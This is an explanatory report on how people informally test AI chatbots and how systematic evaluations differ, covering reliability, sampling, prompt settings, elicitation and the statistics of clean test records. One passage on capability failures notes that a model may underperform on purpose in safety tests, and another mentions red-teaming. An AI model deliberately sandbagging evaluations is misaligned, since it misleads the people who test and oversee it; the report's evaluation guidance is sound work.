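# Informal user testing of AI systems: what it can show about capability and safety, and who is qualified to evaluate

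## What casual testing is and what it can be asked to show

Informal testing of an AI system means trying it with one's own prompts (the questions or instructions a user types) and judging the answers by impression, with no fixed plan or scoring rule. Users and developers often call it "vibe-testing" or a "vibe check". In a systematic evaluation, the tester decides in advance what claim to test, which tasks and settings to use, how many trials to run and how to score the answers, and records these decisions so that others can repeat the test. The most familiar systematic evaluations are benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, usually with known answers, on which developers publish their models' scores.

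Professionals test informally too, as van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues found in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026). They interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models, the text-trained networks behind chatbots. Twelve began with vibe checks, though only three could explain at all clearly what they did. One data scientist used the checks to work out what to look for, then generated larger batches of answers under varied settings for users to rate. A designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for character after character and scored the answers out of ten in a spreadsheet. She still described the result as based on vibes, because each score depended on whether a line sounded right to her. Informal and systematic testing therefore differ by degree, and a test can use an orderly set of prompts but still be scored by impression.

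### The basic terms

A model is the trained network, while a system is the product around it, with its instructions, tools and safeguards (measures that stop it from giving or doing certain things, such as trained refusals and filters). *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI Safety Institute, illustrates why the difference matters. A model's tendency to make things up may appear as a false historical date, but in a customer-service chatbot it may produce a refund policy the company never had. Anyone who types into a chat window is testing a system, so the result may not carry over to another product built on the same model.

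Capability is what a model can do under favourable conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The paper separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). A competent model can perform badly because the prompt was unclear, it lacked a tool or its training led it to decline. Elicitation means removing such obstacles through better prompts, tools, more computing time or further training. *Position* (2025) argues that even formal benchmarks commonly treat a score as a measurement of capability without defining "capability".

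Reliability is how often a system does a task correctly under the conditions in which people use it. A single pass rate can hide the difference between capability and reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes an imaginary model that attempts ten tasks four times each. At first it solves nine tasks on every attempt and never solves the tenth. If it lost capability, it might solve six tasks every time and the other four never. If it lost reliability instead, it might still solve nine tasks at least once each, but none of them all four times. Both versions could succeed in 24 of 40 attempts, a pass rate of 60%. Users could learn which tasks to avoid with the less capable version, but they would have to check everything the less reliable one did.

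Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked for this gap in real agents, systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They ran every task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Their consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A task that an agent always solves, or always fails, scores 1. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score only 0.04. Consistency was low across all the models. Their measure of reliability also included robustness to rewording and the predictability of failures. They found that overall reliability had improved only slightly over two years of rapid gains in accuracy.

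Propensity is how a model tends to behave when it could behave in several ways. For example, a model may be able to ask for missing information but usually guess instead.

In this report, a rater scores single answers or picks the better of two. An evaluator, who may be a person or an organisation, designs, runs and interprets the test. A casual user does both jobs, usually without noticing the second. Evaluation draws on subject expertise and measurement expertise. Subject expertise is knowledge of the task's field, such as medicine or law, and measurement expertise is knowledge of test design, sampling, scoring and statistics. An independent evaluator is one outside the developer whose pay, career and right to publish do not depend on the findings.

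### How users vibe-test, and what it tells them

*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) studies vibe-testing as a practice in its own right, starting with a survey of 51 volunteers. Of these, 82% said they had vibe-tested a model. Among those who answered the question, 86% had encountered a model that felt significantly better or worse than its published scores indicated. The most common method was trying tasks from one's own work (74%), followed by comparing the outputs of different models (65%). Only 39% typically ran the same prompt again to see whether the answer held. About half improvised their prompts each time, and one in ten kept a consistent set.

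These figures describe enthusiasts, because Itzhak and colleagues recruited through social media posts aimed at a technical audience. Of the respondents, 94% were AI experts or had another technical background. The paper's text describes the remaining 6%, three people, as non-technical, but its table of answers lists them as "somewhat technical". The survey can show how practised users test AI systems, but it has very little evidence on how people without a technical background, such as a nurse or a shopkeeper, do so.

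The second source was a collection of 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, chosen for variety and concrete detail. With help from language models, Itzhak and colleagues picked out each passage in which somebody tried a specific task and gave a subjective verdict, then grouped the ways these tests differed. Testers' prompts varied in the kind of task, its difficulty, how much background they supplied and how much they deliberately left vague. Testers also looked for different things in an answer, such as clarity, tone, fit with their work or how hard the model was to steer. Itzhak and colleagues therefore define vibe-testing as testing in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers.

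Itzhak and colleagues automated this adaptation to find out whether it changes the verdict. They wrote four user profiles, from a beginner student to an advanced developer, and had a language model rewrite benchmark programming problems as each user might put them. In one case, a one-line request for a function that checks whether two numbers differ in one bit became a long request from a statistics student who wanted plain code and short explanations. Two models then answered. If only one solution passed the benchmark's tests, that model won. Otherwise, language models compared the answers using the profile's criteria.

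Personalising the problems often changed which model won. Judged from the beginner's perspective, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original problems and 77% on the personalised versions. Rewording alone does not explain the jump, because GPT-5.1 won only 6% on neutral paraphrases, which changed the wording but added nothing about the user. The likely reason is that GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions by default, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote like a tutor. When the prompt asked for explanation, GPT-5.1 supplied it. But from the advanced developer's perspective, GPT-5.1 came out ahead on both the original and personalised versions, and results for two models from the Qwen family changed much less.

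The measured shift may be unreliable in size, partly because GPT-5.1 was both one of the rewriters and one of the judges in its own matches. Simple favouritism is a less likely explanation, though, because a similar swing (from 48% to 93% for the beginner) appeared between Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B, where GPT-5.1 did not judge. Human raters have not confirmed the shift. Six graduate students mostly agreed with the automated judges on the original prompts, but on eight comparisons with personalised prompts, the students agreed even with each other on only 28% of the separate judgements, counting ties. Itzhak and colleagues call that part of the result inconclusive.

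Even so, the study makes a good case for informal testing as a guide to personal fit. A benchmark uses the same wording and the same standard of success for everybody. If preferences depend on how a person asks and what she values, she cannot learn from a benchmark which of two models will suit her, but she might from an hour of trying them on her own tasks. She is the best available judge of fit, but her impressions cannot establish whether a model's answers are correct, which 92% of the respondents said matters to them.

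Judging fit can also take longer than an hour. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, the software engineer Goedecke recalls that the general reaction to GPT-5's release was very negative. Three months later, a version of it was his preferred model for programming with agents. He reached that view by giving it problems he was already working on, which is slow because he had to understand each problem well enough to judge the solution.

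### Four claims from one session

Besides forming a preference, people who try a system claim that it can do something, does it reliably, cannot do it, or is safe. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Suppose the manager of a small clinic is considering a chatbot for patients' messages. She pastes in the clinic's policy sheet and asks 20 questions, each once. Twelve are about administration, such as late cancellations and referral letters, and all twelve answers are right when she checks them against the sheet. Four are about preparing for blood tests and minor procedures, and the answers look sensible to her. One asks for next month's staff rota, and the chatbot books a nurse into two rooms at the same time. In the last three, she poses as a stranger and asks for another patient's appointment times, and the chatbot declines each time.

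Her evening of testing best supports the claim "It can do this." She knows the clinic's rules and checked the answers, so she can justifiably say that the chatbot can answer administrative questions like the twelve she asked. Even one verified success is strong evidence for such a claim if luck is an unlikely explanation. A correct account of a cancellation policy with three exceptions is therefore much better evidence than a correct "yes". The four answers about medical preparation are weaker evidence, because she found them plausible but could not tell a sound instruction from a well-written wrong one.

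Her test doesn't show whether the chatbot does this reliably. She used her own wording, on one evening, and never repeated a question. Patients will write in fragments and leave out important details, and Rabanser and colleagues found that many models remained sensitive to superficial rewording, even though most coped well with technical faults. Even if she got 20 faultless answers out of 20, the true error rate could still be about one in seven. How much this matters depends on who checks the chatbot's replies before they reach patients. Rabanser and colleagues point out that if an agent fails on one task in ten, and nobody can predict which one, people may still find it helpful as an assistant but shouldn't let it act alone. The manager's evidence might justify a trial week in which a receptionist reads every draft, but hardly one in which replies go straight to patients.

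The manager saw the chatbot fail once to produce a usable rota, which doesn't show that it lacks the capability. It might have succeeded with the staff's hours in a table, a tool for running code or more computing time. To show that a model lacks a capability, an evaluator has to try hard to bring it out and keep failing, and the harder they try, the stronger the evidence. The manager can still say that this product did not produce a usable rota when she asked in the way she normally would. If she has no time to experiment, that may be all she needs to know for her decision.

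Her evidence is weakest on safety. The chatbot refused three direct requests, but calling it safe also implies that it would hold up against persistent or devious strangers and requests she did not think of. It also implies that the chatbot would avoid ordinary mistakes, such as telling a patient to eat before a test that requires fasting. If it had disclosed one appointment, that would have been enough to show a serious fault, but one evening without a disclosure is far from enough to show that no such fault exists.

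### The steps of a systematic evaluation

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its first guidance for outside evaluators (UK AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, 2026). The guidance, *Best Practice*, covers automated evaluations, in which a program or another language model does the scoring. The order of steps it sets out also suits other tests, including one that the clinic manager might run.

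1. The evaluator states the objective, because the purpose shapes every later choice. The manager's might be to decide whether the chatbot may answer administrative messages without a receptionist reading the replies.
2. Next comes the thing to be measured, or "measurement construct". It needs a precise working definition and a note of what it leaves out. Here it could be the share of administrative questions that the chatbot answers in agreement with the clinic's written policy, with medical questions excluded.
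3. The evaluator then chooses tasks that fit the definition, checking their quality, number and difficulty, and whether the model may have met them in training. The guidance assumes that a suitable test already exists. No public benchmark covers one clinic's cancellation rules, so the manager would need real messages from past months with the names removed.
4. The protocol lays down which items to use, how to word and submit them, and how to score the answers. Elicitation belongs at this stage, on items kept apart from those that produce the final result. The manager would write her scoring rule now, before the test answers can sway her: an invented policy counts as wrong, however courteous the reply.
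5. The runs start small, to catch faults in the test itself. In the full run the evaluator tries each item several times and keeps complete logs, along with the version of the model and all the settings.
6. Scoring applies the rule from the protocol to every answer. If software does the grading, people check a sample of its verdicts. The evaluator reports the uncertainty of the result and reads the transcripts of failures, since a wrong answer may come from a misread instruction or a broken test.

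Informal testing still has a place in this scheme. The Network recommends setting aside two to five items to explore by hand before any tuning begins. The manager's evening of testing would serve well as that stage, because she found the double-booked nurse and learned that she needs a clinician for the questions about preparation.

The scheme also doesn't cover some things she wants to know. The summary of the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) lists the interpretation of results, tests of propensity and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) among the topics the guidance leaves out. The manager could follow all six steps, get a sound figure for administrative questions, and still not know whether a determined stranger could get a patient's appointment times out of the chatbot.

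## Choosing the questions and the settings

The clinic manager asked the chatbot 20 questions, but her patients will ask thousands, so any decision she makes about it relies on a guess about how it will answer the questions she didn't try. Her decision also depends on the settings she happened to use, which casual testers seldom write down or even notice.

### How people generalise from a few answers

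In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalization function" for how a person who has seen a model's answer to one question changes her estimate of whether it will get another right. For example, someone who sees a chatbot solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage school arithmetic, but will probably conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature.

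These guesses determine what work people give a model. A benchmark uses a fixed distribution of questions. If p(x) is the weight of question x, and t(x) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model's score is the sum of p(x) × t(x) over all questions. In everyday use, people choose the questions, partly according to what they believe the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with h(x|f), a weight that depends on the model f. A model that beats another on every benchmark can therefore do worse in everyday use, because people bring it questions it cannot answer.

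They imagine one model that answers all arithmetic questions correctly and nothing else, and another that also answers multivariable calculus questions but fails at simpler single-variable ones. The calculus model is at least as good on every question. Users of the arithmetic model soon learn to give it only arithmetic, while users who have watched the calculus model solve multivariable problems may trust it with all their mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each type, the arithmetic model answers 100 and gets them all right, while the calculus model answers 300 and gets 100 wrong. The calculus model also gives 100 more correct answers, so it is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct one does good. That is almost certainly true for an engineer, but it may not be for a student checking homework.

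To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements in an online survey, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Respondents estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly paired questions, nobody revised their estimate, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would lead to revisions. BERT predicted that people would be more likely to revise an estimate after seeing a wrong answer than a correct one, with average probabilities of 46% and 32%.

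The researchers then used BERT's predictions in place of users' expectations and compared them with the performance of eight models. When the simulated users gave a model every question they thought it more likely than not to get right, GPT-4 matched their expectations best. When errors were so serious that users wanted 99% confidence, GPT-4 matched them worst, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that short interactions make people overconfident about the largest models. The gap is small, though. At 99%, GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best match, the much weaker Alpaca, scored 0.392, in an estimate from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The simulated users had also seen only one answer each. All eight models are now several generations old, so the ranking is out of date, but the distinction between a fixed set of questions and a set that users choose applies to any model.

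### Hard questions right, easy ones wrong

Perhaps the most tempting inference is that a model that answers hard questions will also answer easy ones. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a level of difficulty below which users could stop worrying about errors. They tested 32 models from three families on five benchmarks, which covered addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and text-processing jobs such as putting a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. They used 15 natural phrasings for each benchmark. They also surveyed people to score the questions' difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how likely an average person was expected to fail.

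Models made more errors on questions that people judged harder, so people's sense of difficulty has some value in predicting errors. But models also got easy questions wrong. No model in the LLaMA family reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. The one exception to the errors on easy questions was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Later models had also mostly stopped avoiding questions, and gave plausible wrong answers where early models had often produced something that was plainly not an answer. A user could see a model add two 50-digit numbers and then fail at "Add 3913 and 92", although "3913 + 92 =" worked.

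The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, so those slips are a poor guide to current products. They do show that testers who ask only hard questions, assuming the model will get easy ones right, can miss errors on the easy ones.

Some of the same researchers have since tried to predict which questions a model will fail. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that an average score is little help in predicting the result on a single question. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 79.8% on a well-known set of competition mathematics problems, but that figure doesn't show which problems it will fail. The researchers' method, ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales of what it demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field or understanding what other people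 believe. Each scale runs from 0, meaning no demand, to a top level of "5 or above". A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's.

The method then estimates a model's ability on each scale from how its success changes as the demand rises. Suppose a model has levels 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a new question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The method predicts that the model will fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale, where the model has only level 2. Across 15 models, predictions from these ratings beat those of predictors trained on the text of the questions, especially on tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor.

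One of the scales measures how much work a question involves. Ten simple sums marked as a single question need no more mathematical ability than one sum, but a model that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. Models also differed in their ability profiles. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that reasoned step by step gained in logic and mathematics and, more surprisingly, in understanding people. A user's sense of what is hard for one model may therefore be a poor guide to the next. These results come from benchmark questions, so they are weaker evidence about long conversations.

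A casual tester can find out which part of a task causes an error without a formal experiment, by asking for simpler versions of the task. If a chatbot double-books a nurse, for example, a clinic manager can ask for the rota again with three nurses instead of twelve, or without the holiday rules.

### Trick questions and favourite puzzles

Many people test a new model with a riddle or an absurd question. For *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020), Kevin Lacker wanted a reliable way to stump OpenAI's new model, so he asked it questions that no normal person would ask. GPT-3 answered that his foot has two eyes and that a blade of grass has one.

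Testers find faults quickly with such questions, and a fault is real however strange the question. But the questions are a bad basis for estimating how often a model fails, because the tester chose them to make it fail. If a model solves 95 of 100 riddles and the tester posts only the five it got wrong, readers see five failures out of five. One contributor to the forum thread *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* complained that people like to share a model's good answers, but critics like to share the bad ones even more.

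Familiar questions can also make a model look more capable than it is. A riddle that has circulated online for years is probably in the training data together with its solution, so a correct answer may come from memory. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate how unusual each question is partly for this reason. Changing the names and numbers helps, but changing one condition so that the well-known solution becomes wrong is better.

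Even a brand-new puzzle is a poor test if it looks nothing like the real work. The clinic's patients will ask about parking and repeat prescriptions. A chatbot that fails every riddle could still answer those questions well, and solving the riddles doesn't mean it won't invent a parking rule.

### Sampling the real work

A systematic evaluator describes the work the system will do before writing any questions. Singapore AISI recommends first mapping all the categories and variations, then picking a suitable number of cases from each. The cases should resemble the job, so a test of a system for medical documentation should use summaries of consultations, not multiple-choice questions. They should also cover the ways people actually phrase requests, including vague and hostile ones.

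The clinic manager could sort last year's messages into categories and draw from each at random, because if she picked them herself, she would tend to pick the memorable ones. She can take extra messages from a rare but serious category, such as fasting before a blood test, as long as she then weights each category's result by its share of real messages. Otherwise the rare category would count for too much. If category k makes up a share w_k of real messages, and the chatbot succeeds on a share p_k of those she tried, its estimated overall success rate is the sum of w_k × p_k.

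Patients wrote the old messages to a receptionist, and asked what they thought a receptionist could answer. It follows from Vafa and colleagues' argument that they will ask the chatbot other things once they notice that it replies at midnight and seems to know some medicine. The manager therefore needs a second sample, from messages that arrive during a trial week.

### Getting the settings right

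The same question can get a good or bad answer depending on how the tester sets up the system. The first step in elicitation is to find out which model is answering.

The writer Gwern Branwen, who tested GPT-3 at length in 2020, gives a cautionary example. Many people without direct access to GPT-3 tried it through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game. The first reply to a custom prompt there always came from the older GPT-2, and the game's makers had retrained their version of GPT-3 on adventure stories. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis used the game to look for questions that GPT-3 would fail, and published a selection of them as evidence of its poor grasp of the world (Marcus and Davis, 2020). When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. Some of that improvement might have come simply from asking again, since a system that fails a question by chance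 will sometimes get it right on a second try.

Free and paid plans create the same uncertainty, since they may provide different models, effort levels or document length limits. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that two companies hosting the same model can offer it with materially different capabilities, for instance if one accepts shorter texts or stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. At the least, a tester should record the product, plan, model name and date.

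The next setting is effort, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. Higher effort usually gives better results but costs more, and the improvement can be especially large in advanced mathematics. Results from trying a hard problem in a product's quick mode apply only to that mode.

Small changes to the prompt had large effects on GPT-3. Gwern reports that its arithmetic improved enormously when the numbers had commas in them, and that better wording raised its score on one language benchmark from below chance to over 70%. In a translation test, a prompt with ten worked examples did worse than a simple layout with none. Models have since become less sensitive to such changes, although Rabanser and colleagues still found that rewording affected results. A fair prompt includes whatever a competent person would need to do the job, such as the relevant documents, the purpose of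 the task and the format of the answer.

Tools can help a model, but they can also spoil a test. A tester who wants to know what a model has learned should turn off web search, because the model may otherwise find the answers to a published test online.

The number of attempts changes what a score means. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem each time it tries. If one attempt counts, it scores 30%. If any success in five attempts counts, it scores 83%, and if at least three of the five must be right, it scores 16%. Taking the best of five suits a programmer whose software automatically rejects bad solutions, but not a patient who will read only one reply. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) compared twelve models as tools for automating student assessment, with three runs each. Several models that were flawless on one run failed outright on another.

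Trying many settings can also inflate a score by luck. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts, each with a 50% chance of success on any question. On a set of ten questions, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one prompt will score eight or more. If she reports that score, she overstates what the model can do. The Network therefore suggests that, after exploring with the first few questions, testers tune on 70–80% of the questions as a starting point and hold back the other 20–30% until the settings are final. It also wants evaluators to record the settings they tried and dropped, so that others can judge whether the test was fair.

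### Can a failure show that an ability is missing?

If results depend this much on settings, a failure may reflect the test more than the model. In July 2020 Gwern wrote that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He reported that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked.

One successful prompt is enough to show that a model can do something. Failed prompts can't prove that it is unable to, because another prompt might work and nobody can try them all. Gwern compares this to an IQ test. A child who dislikes the psychologist can easily fail on purpose, but it is hard for any child to do brilliantly by accident.

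A success doesn't quite prove that a system has a capability. It can come from luck or memory, and a persistent tester can manufacture one. If she asks a yes-or-no question in five different ways, random guessing would produce at least one right answer about 97% of the time. If she knows the answer and keeps rewording the question until it appears, she is helping the system reach it. The evidence is much better if she settles on a prompt using some questions and it then succeeds on new ones.

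Repeated failures can support a claim that a model can't do something, even though its defenders can always blame the prompt. Suppose a tester thinks it as likely as not that a model has an ability, and that if it does, any one sensible attempt would still fail 40% of the time. One failure lowers the probability that the model has the ability to 29%, three lower it to 6% and five to 1%. This calculation assumes that the attempts fail for independent reasons and that the model is not underperforming on purpose, which is mainly a worry in safety tests. Repeating the same bad prompt five times therefore gives little more evidence than trying it once. It is much more informative to vary the five attempts by changing the wording, adding examples, raising the effort, supplying a tool and splitting the task into steps, because each change addresses a different possible reason for the failure.

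Gwern reasoned this way when he tested whether GPT-3 could learn parity, which means telling whether a string contains an odd or an even number of ones. He looked at the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the two possible answers, rather than only counting wrong ones. The probabilities stayed at almost exactly 50:50 however many examples he added. If they had leaned towards the right answer, a better prompt might have brought out the ability, but an even split gives much less reason to expect that. A tester can therefore learn more from the pattern of a failure than from counting more failures.

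The same caution applies when comparing models with people. *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements* (2026) re-examined short puzzles designed to mislead language models. People did reasonably well when they could look back and forth between the statements and the question. When rereading was harder, their accuracy fell below that of a range of models. Llama-2-70b, a model from 2023, had perfect accuracy when scored by comparing the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers.

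### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

A 2022 dispute involved both halves of the argument. In his Economist essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter reported questions that he and his colleague David Bender had asked GPT-3. When asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, it gave 18 hours and 33 minutes. When asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it gave a date in October 2017. Hofstadter called GPT-3 "cluelessly clueless" and concluded that there were no concepts behind its fluent prose. He argued that most users missed this because they asked easy questions whose answers were already on the web.

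In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, rictic, a user of the online forum LessWrong, replied by changing only the prompt. In the new prompt, which Willison reproduces in *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions*, rictic introduced a series of questions and asked GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to any that were nonsense. With this prompt, rictic claimed, GPT-3 could often tell sense from nonsense.

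Arram Sabeti's *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* describes a similar introduction that Nick Cammarata of OpenAI had used two years earlier, in 2020. According to Cammarata, GPT-3 was completing a conversation the way the AI character in it seemed likely to talk, so it made up an answer if nothing in the text suggested that the character might object to a question. One commenter on rictic's post pointed out that if Hofstadter's questions came from a single session, each invented answer became part of the text GPT-3 was continuing and made another more likely.

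Ernest Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. He allowed a third reply, "I don't know", added a few examples to the prompt, and published every question he tried with that prompt. When he asked whether there were any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, GPT-3 answered "yo be real". When he asked whether someone could put a tomato on top of their driver's license, it answered "I don't know". Davis concluded that GPT-3 seemed to do better than chance on a very small sample but was certainly not reliable.

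Another commenter argued that rictic's introduction had made the task much easier. In ordinary text, perhaps one question in 10,000 is nonsense. After an announcement that some of the questions may be nonsense, the starting probability might be one in three. To reach 80% confidence that a question is nonsense, a model needs evidence that favours nonsense by a factor of 8 if it starts from one in three, and by a factor of about 40,000 if it starts from one in 10,000. A crude clue, such as "Obama" and "prime number" in the same sentence, might be enough with the announcement but far too weak without it. On this view, the changed prompt tested a weaker ability than the one Hofstadter had in mind.

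Changing other settings improved some answers and worsened others. In one commenter's run, GPT-3's answer was that Erasmus Darwin had visited the Channel Islands. When someone else had it generate 20 answers and keep the most likely one, the answer was that there was no record of such a visit. But the answer to whether ten elephants would fit in a Tesla changed from a plain "no" to "yo be real". One of Hofstadter's own questions was also flawed, because a man had crossed the Channel on foot, through the tunnel, in about 11 hours.

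Hofstadter's questions revealed a fault in GPT-3 as most people used it: it answered nonsense questions as if they made sense. They gave much weaker support to his conclusion that it could not recognise nonsense at all. The results with the changed prompt count against that conclusion, though Davis's results limit how strongly. The fault was short-lived. Later in 2022, commenters reported that the new ChatGPT handled Hofstadter's examples without any special prompt.

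### When default settings are the right ones

Default settings are the right ones for testing a claim about what people will get from a product as it comes. The clinic's patients will not raise the effort level or tell the chatbot how to handle odd questions. Many people get less out of a model than it can give, and the result should reflect that shortfall. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory.

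A tester's own account may have saved instructions and memories of old conversations that change the chatbot's answers, so a new account better shows what a new user would see. If the clinic plans to write its own instructions for the chatbot, the manager should test it with those instructions, because that is the version patients will use.

Default settings are usually the wrong choice for testing a claim about a model's limits, such as the claim that it is too weak to help with something dangerous. When testers compare models, the right settings depend on the purpose. The Network says that the scoring rule should always be the same for every model, but that the prompts need not be. If an office will use one standard prompt whichever product it buys, it should test both products with that prompt. To find out which model can do more, testers should give each one the prompt that suits it best.

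### A plan for testing contract review

"Is it good at contract review?" is too vague to test. Suppose three lawyers at a company ask this about an AI assistant because they want to know whether they can stop reading every contract in full. They receive 600 contracts a year and have a playbook, a document that sets out which terms the company accepts. They could test whether the assistant, given a contract and the playbook, finds every serious departure from the playbook and points to the right clause. This test leaves out drafting, negotiation and contracts under foreign law.

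A contract counts as a pass if the assistant finds every serious departure that a lawyer marked beforehand. The lawyers count false alarms separately, because an assistant that flagged every clause would always pass. They then sort last year's contracts by type and draw some at random from each group. The figures here, including the results, are invented.

| Type of contract | Received last year | Share of all contracts | Tested | Passed |
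|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreements | 300 | 50% | 30 | 27 |
| Short service contracts | 180 | 30% | 30 | 24 |
| Long contracts with annexes | 90 | 15% | 20 | 12 |
| Data-processing terms | 30 | 5% | 20 | 10 |

The random draw includes dull contracts and ones with nothing wrong in them, which the lawyers would never have picked as tests. The lawyers' own files are also less likely to be in the training data than templates from the web. The assistant passes on 73 of the 100 contracts, but the sample contains too many of the difficult types. Weighted by the mix of contracts the company receives, the pass rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 80.5%. The separate rows are more useful than either total. The lawyers might let the assistant do the first reading of confidentiality agreements and keep reading the long contracts themselves.

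They also note what makes each contract difficult, such as its length, odd wording or an annex that overrides the main text. If most failures involve overriding annexes, they know to look at those first.

One of the lawyers has a favourite test, a renewal clause hidden among the definitions, which goes into a separate set of awkward cases with some bad scans and a few vague requests such as "anything nasty in this?" Results from that set are not counted in the 80.5%. Following Singapore AISI's advice, the lawyers also list failures that they will not accept even once, such as missing an unlimited liability or quoting a clause that isn't in the contract. If one occurs, they have to fix the cause and test again. The other errors have no obvious pass mark, so the lawyers compare the assistant with a colleague who reads the same contracts at normal speed.

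Before the main test, the lawyers explore with four other contracts and use 40 more to settle the instructions. The Network suggests a much larger share for tuning, but it calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number usually matters more. The lawyers have only one set of instructions to settle, so 40 contracts should be enough. These are their settings:

- They use the company's business account, because that is what they will work with. They record the plan, the model's name and the dates, and repeat part of the test whenever the provider changes the model.
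- Effort stays at the level they expect to use every day. On the tuning contracts they also try the highest level, to see whether the longer wait is worth it.
- The prompt is the playbook plus one fixed instruction. They stop editing it before the assistant sees any of the 100 test contracts.
- They upload files in the form in which they arrived and leave web search off, since the playbook contains the rules they want applied.
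- Every contract gets a new conversation with memory off, so that terms from one cannot turn up in the review of another.
- The first answer is the one that counts, because a busy lawyer will read only one. They repeat some contracts to see how much the answers vary, without giving the assistant a second chance to pass.

If the lawyers wanted to show that no current assistant could do this work, they would need to test the strongest model they could get, at its highest effort setting, with a legal database, several attempts, and prompts written by someone skilled. A failure under those conditions would be much stronger evidence than a failure in their business account, but a success would not show how well the business account would perform.

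## How many tries a claim needs

The three lawyers had a list of failures they would not accept even once, such as quoting a clause that isn't in the contract. If the assistant never does this in their 100 test contracts, it could still do it in as many as 3% of contracts, or about 18 of the 600 they receive in a year. A test without failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, and lowering that limit takes more trials.

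### What a clean record rules out

If a system fails on a share p of trials, it gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n independent trials with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value left is the one for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05, so the 95% upper limit is:

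p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so 3/n is a good approximation when n is above about 30. After 20 clean trials the limit is about 14%, which is the "one in seven" that applied to the clinic manager's 20 questions. After 300 it is 1%, and after 30,000 it is 1 in 10,000.

The limit isn't an estimate of the failure rate. The manager can't tell from 20 right answers whether the chatbot is perfect or fails 3% of the time, because a chatbot with that failure rate would also quite often get all 20 right.

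A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. With one failure in 300 trials, the lawyers could claim only a rate below 1.6%, rather than below 1%. To get back to 1%, they would need about 470 trials in total with no second failure.

By the same formula, a tester needs about 3/p trials without a failure to show that a failure rate is below p. In *New Paper*, a plain-language account of their work on agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an agent acting alone where the stakes are high needs to be right 99.9% to 99.999% of the time before the unpredictability of its failures stops mattering. Showing that with a clean record would take between 3,000 and 300,000 trials, which nobody runs by hand in a chat window.

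### How an informal session weakens the limit

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, which is why the lawyers drew their contracts at random. An informal session usually breaks both assumptions, which makes the true limit higher than the formula gives.

Suppose the clinic manager asks about four policies in five wordings each, and the chatbot gets all five wordings of a policy right or all five wrong. Her 20 questions then count as only four independent trials, so the limit is 53% instead of 14%. If she asks all 20 in one conversation, the chatbot can also reuse its earlier answers and any corrections she made.

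People also undercount failures. If one answer out of 20 is wrong, and the manager rewords the question and counts only the second, correct answer, she records no failures. Had she counted the wrong answer, her upper limit on the failure rate would have been about 22%.

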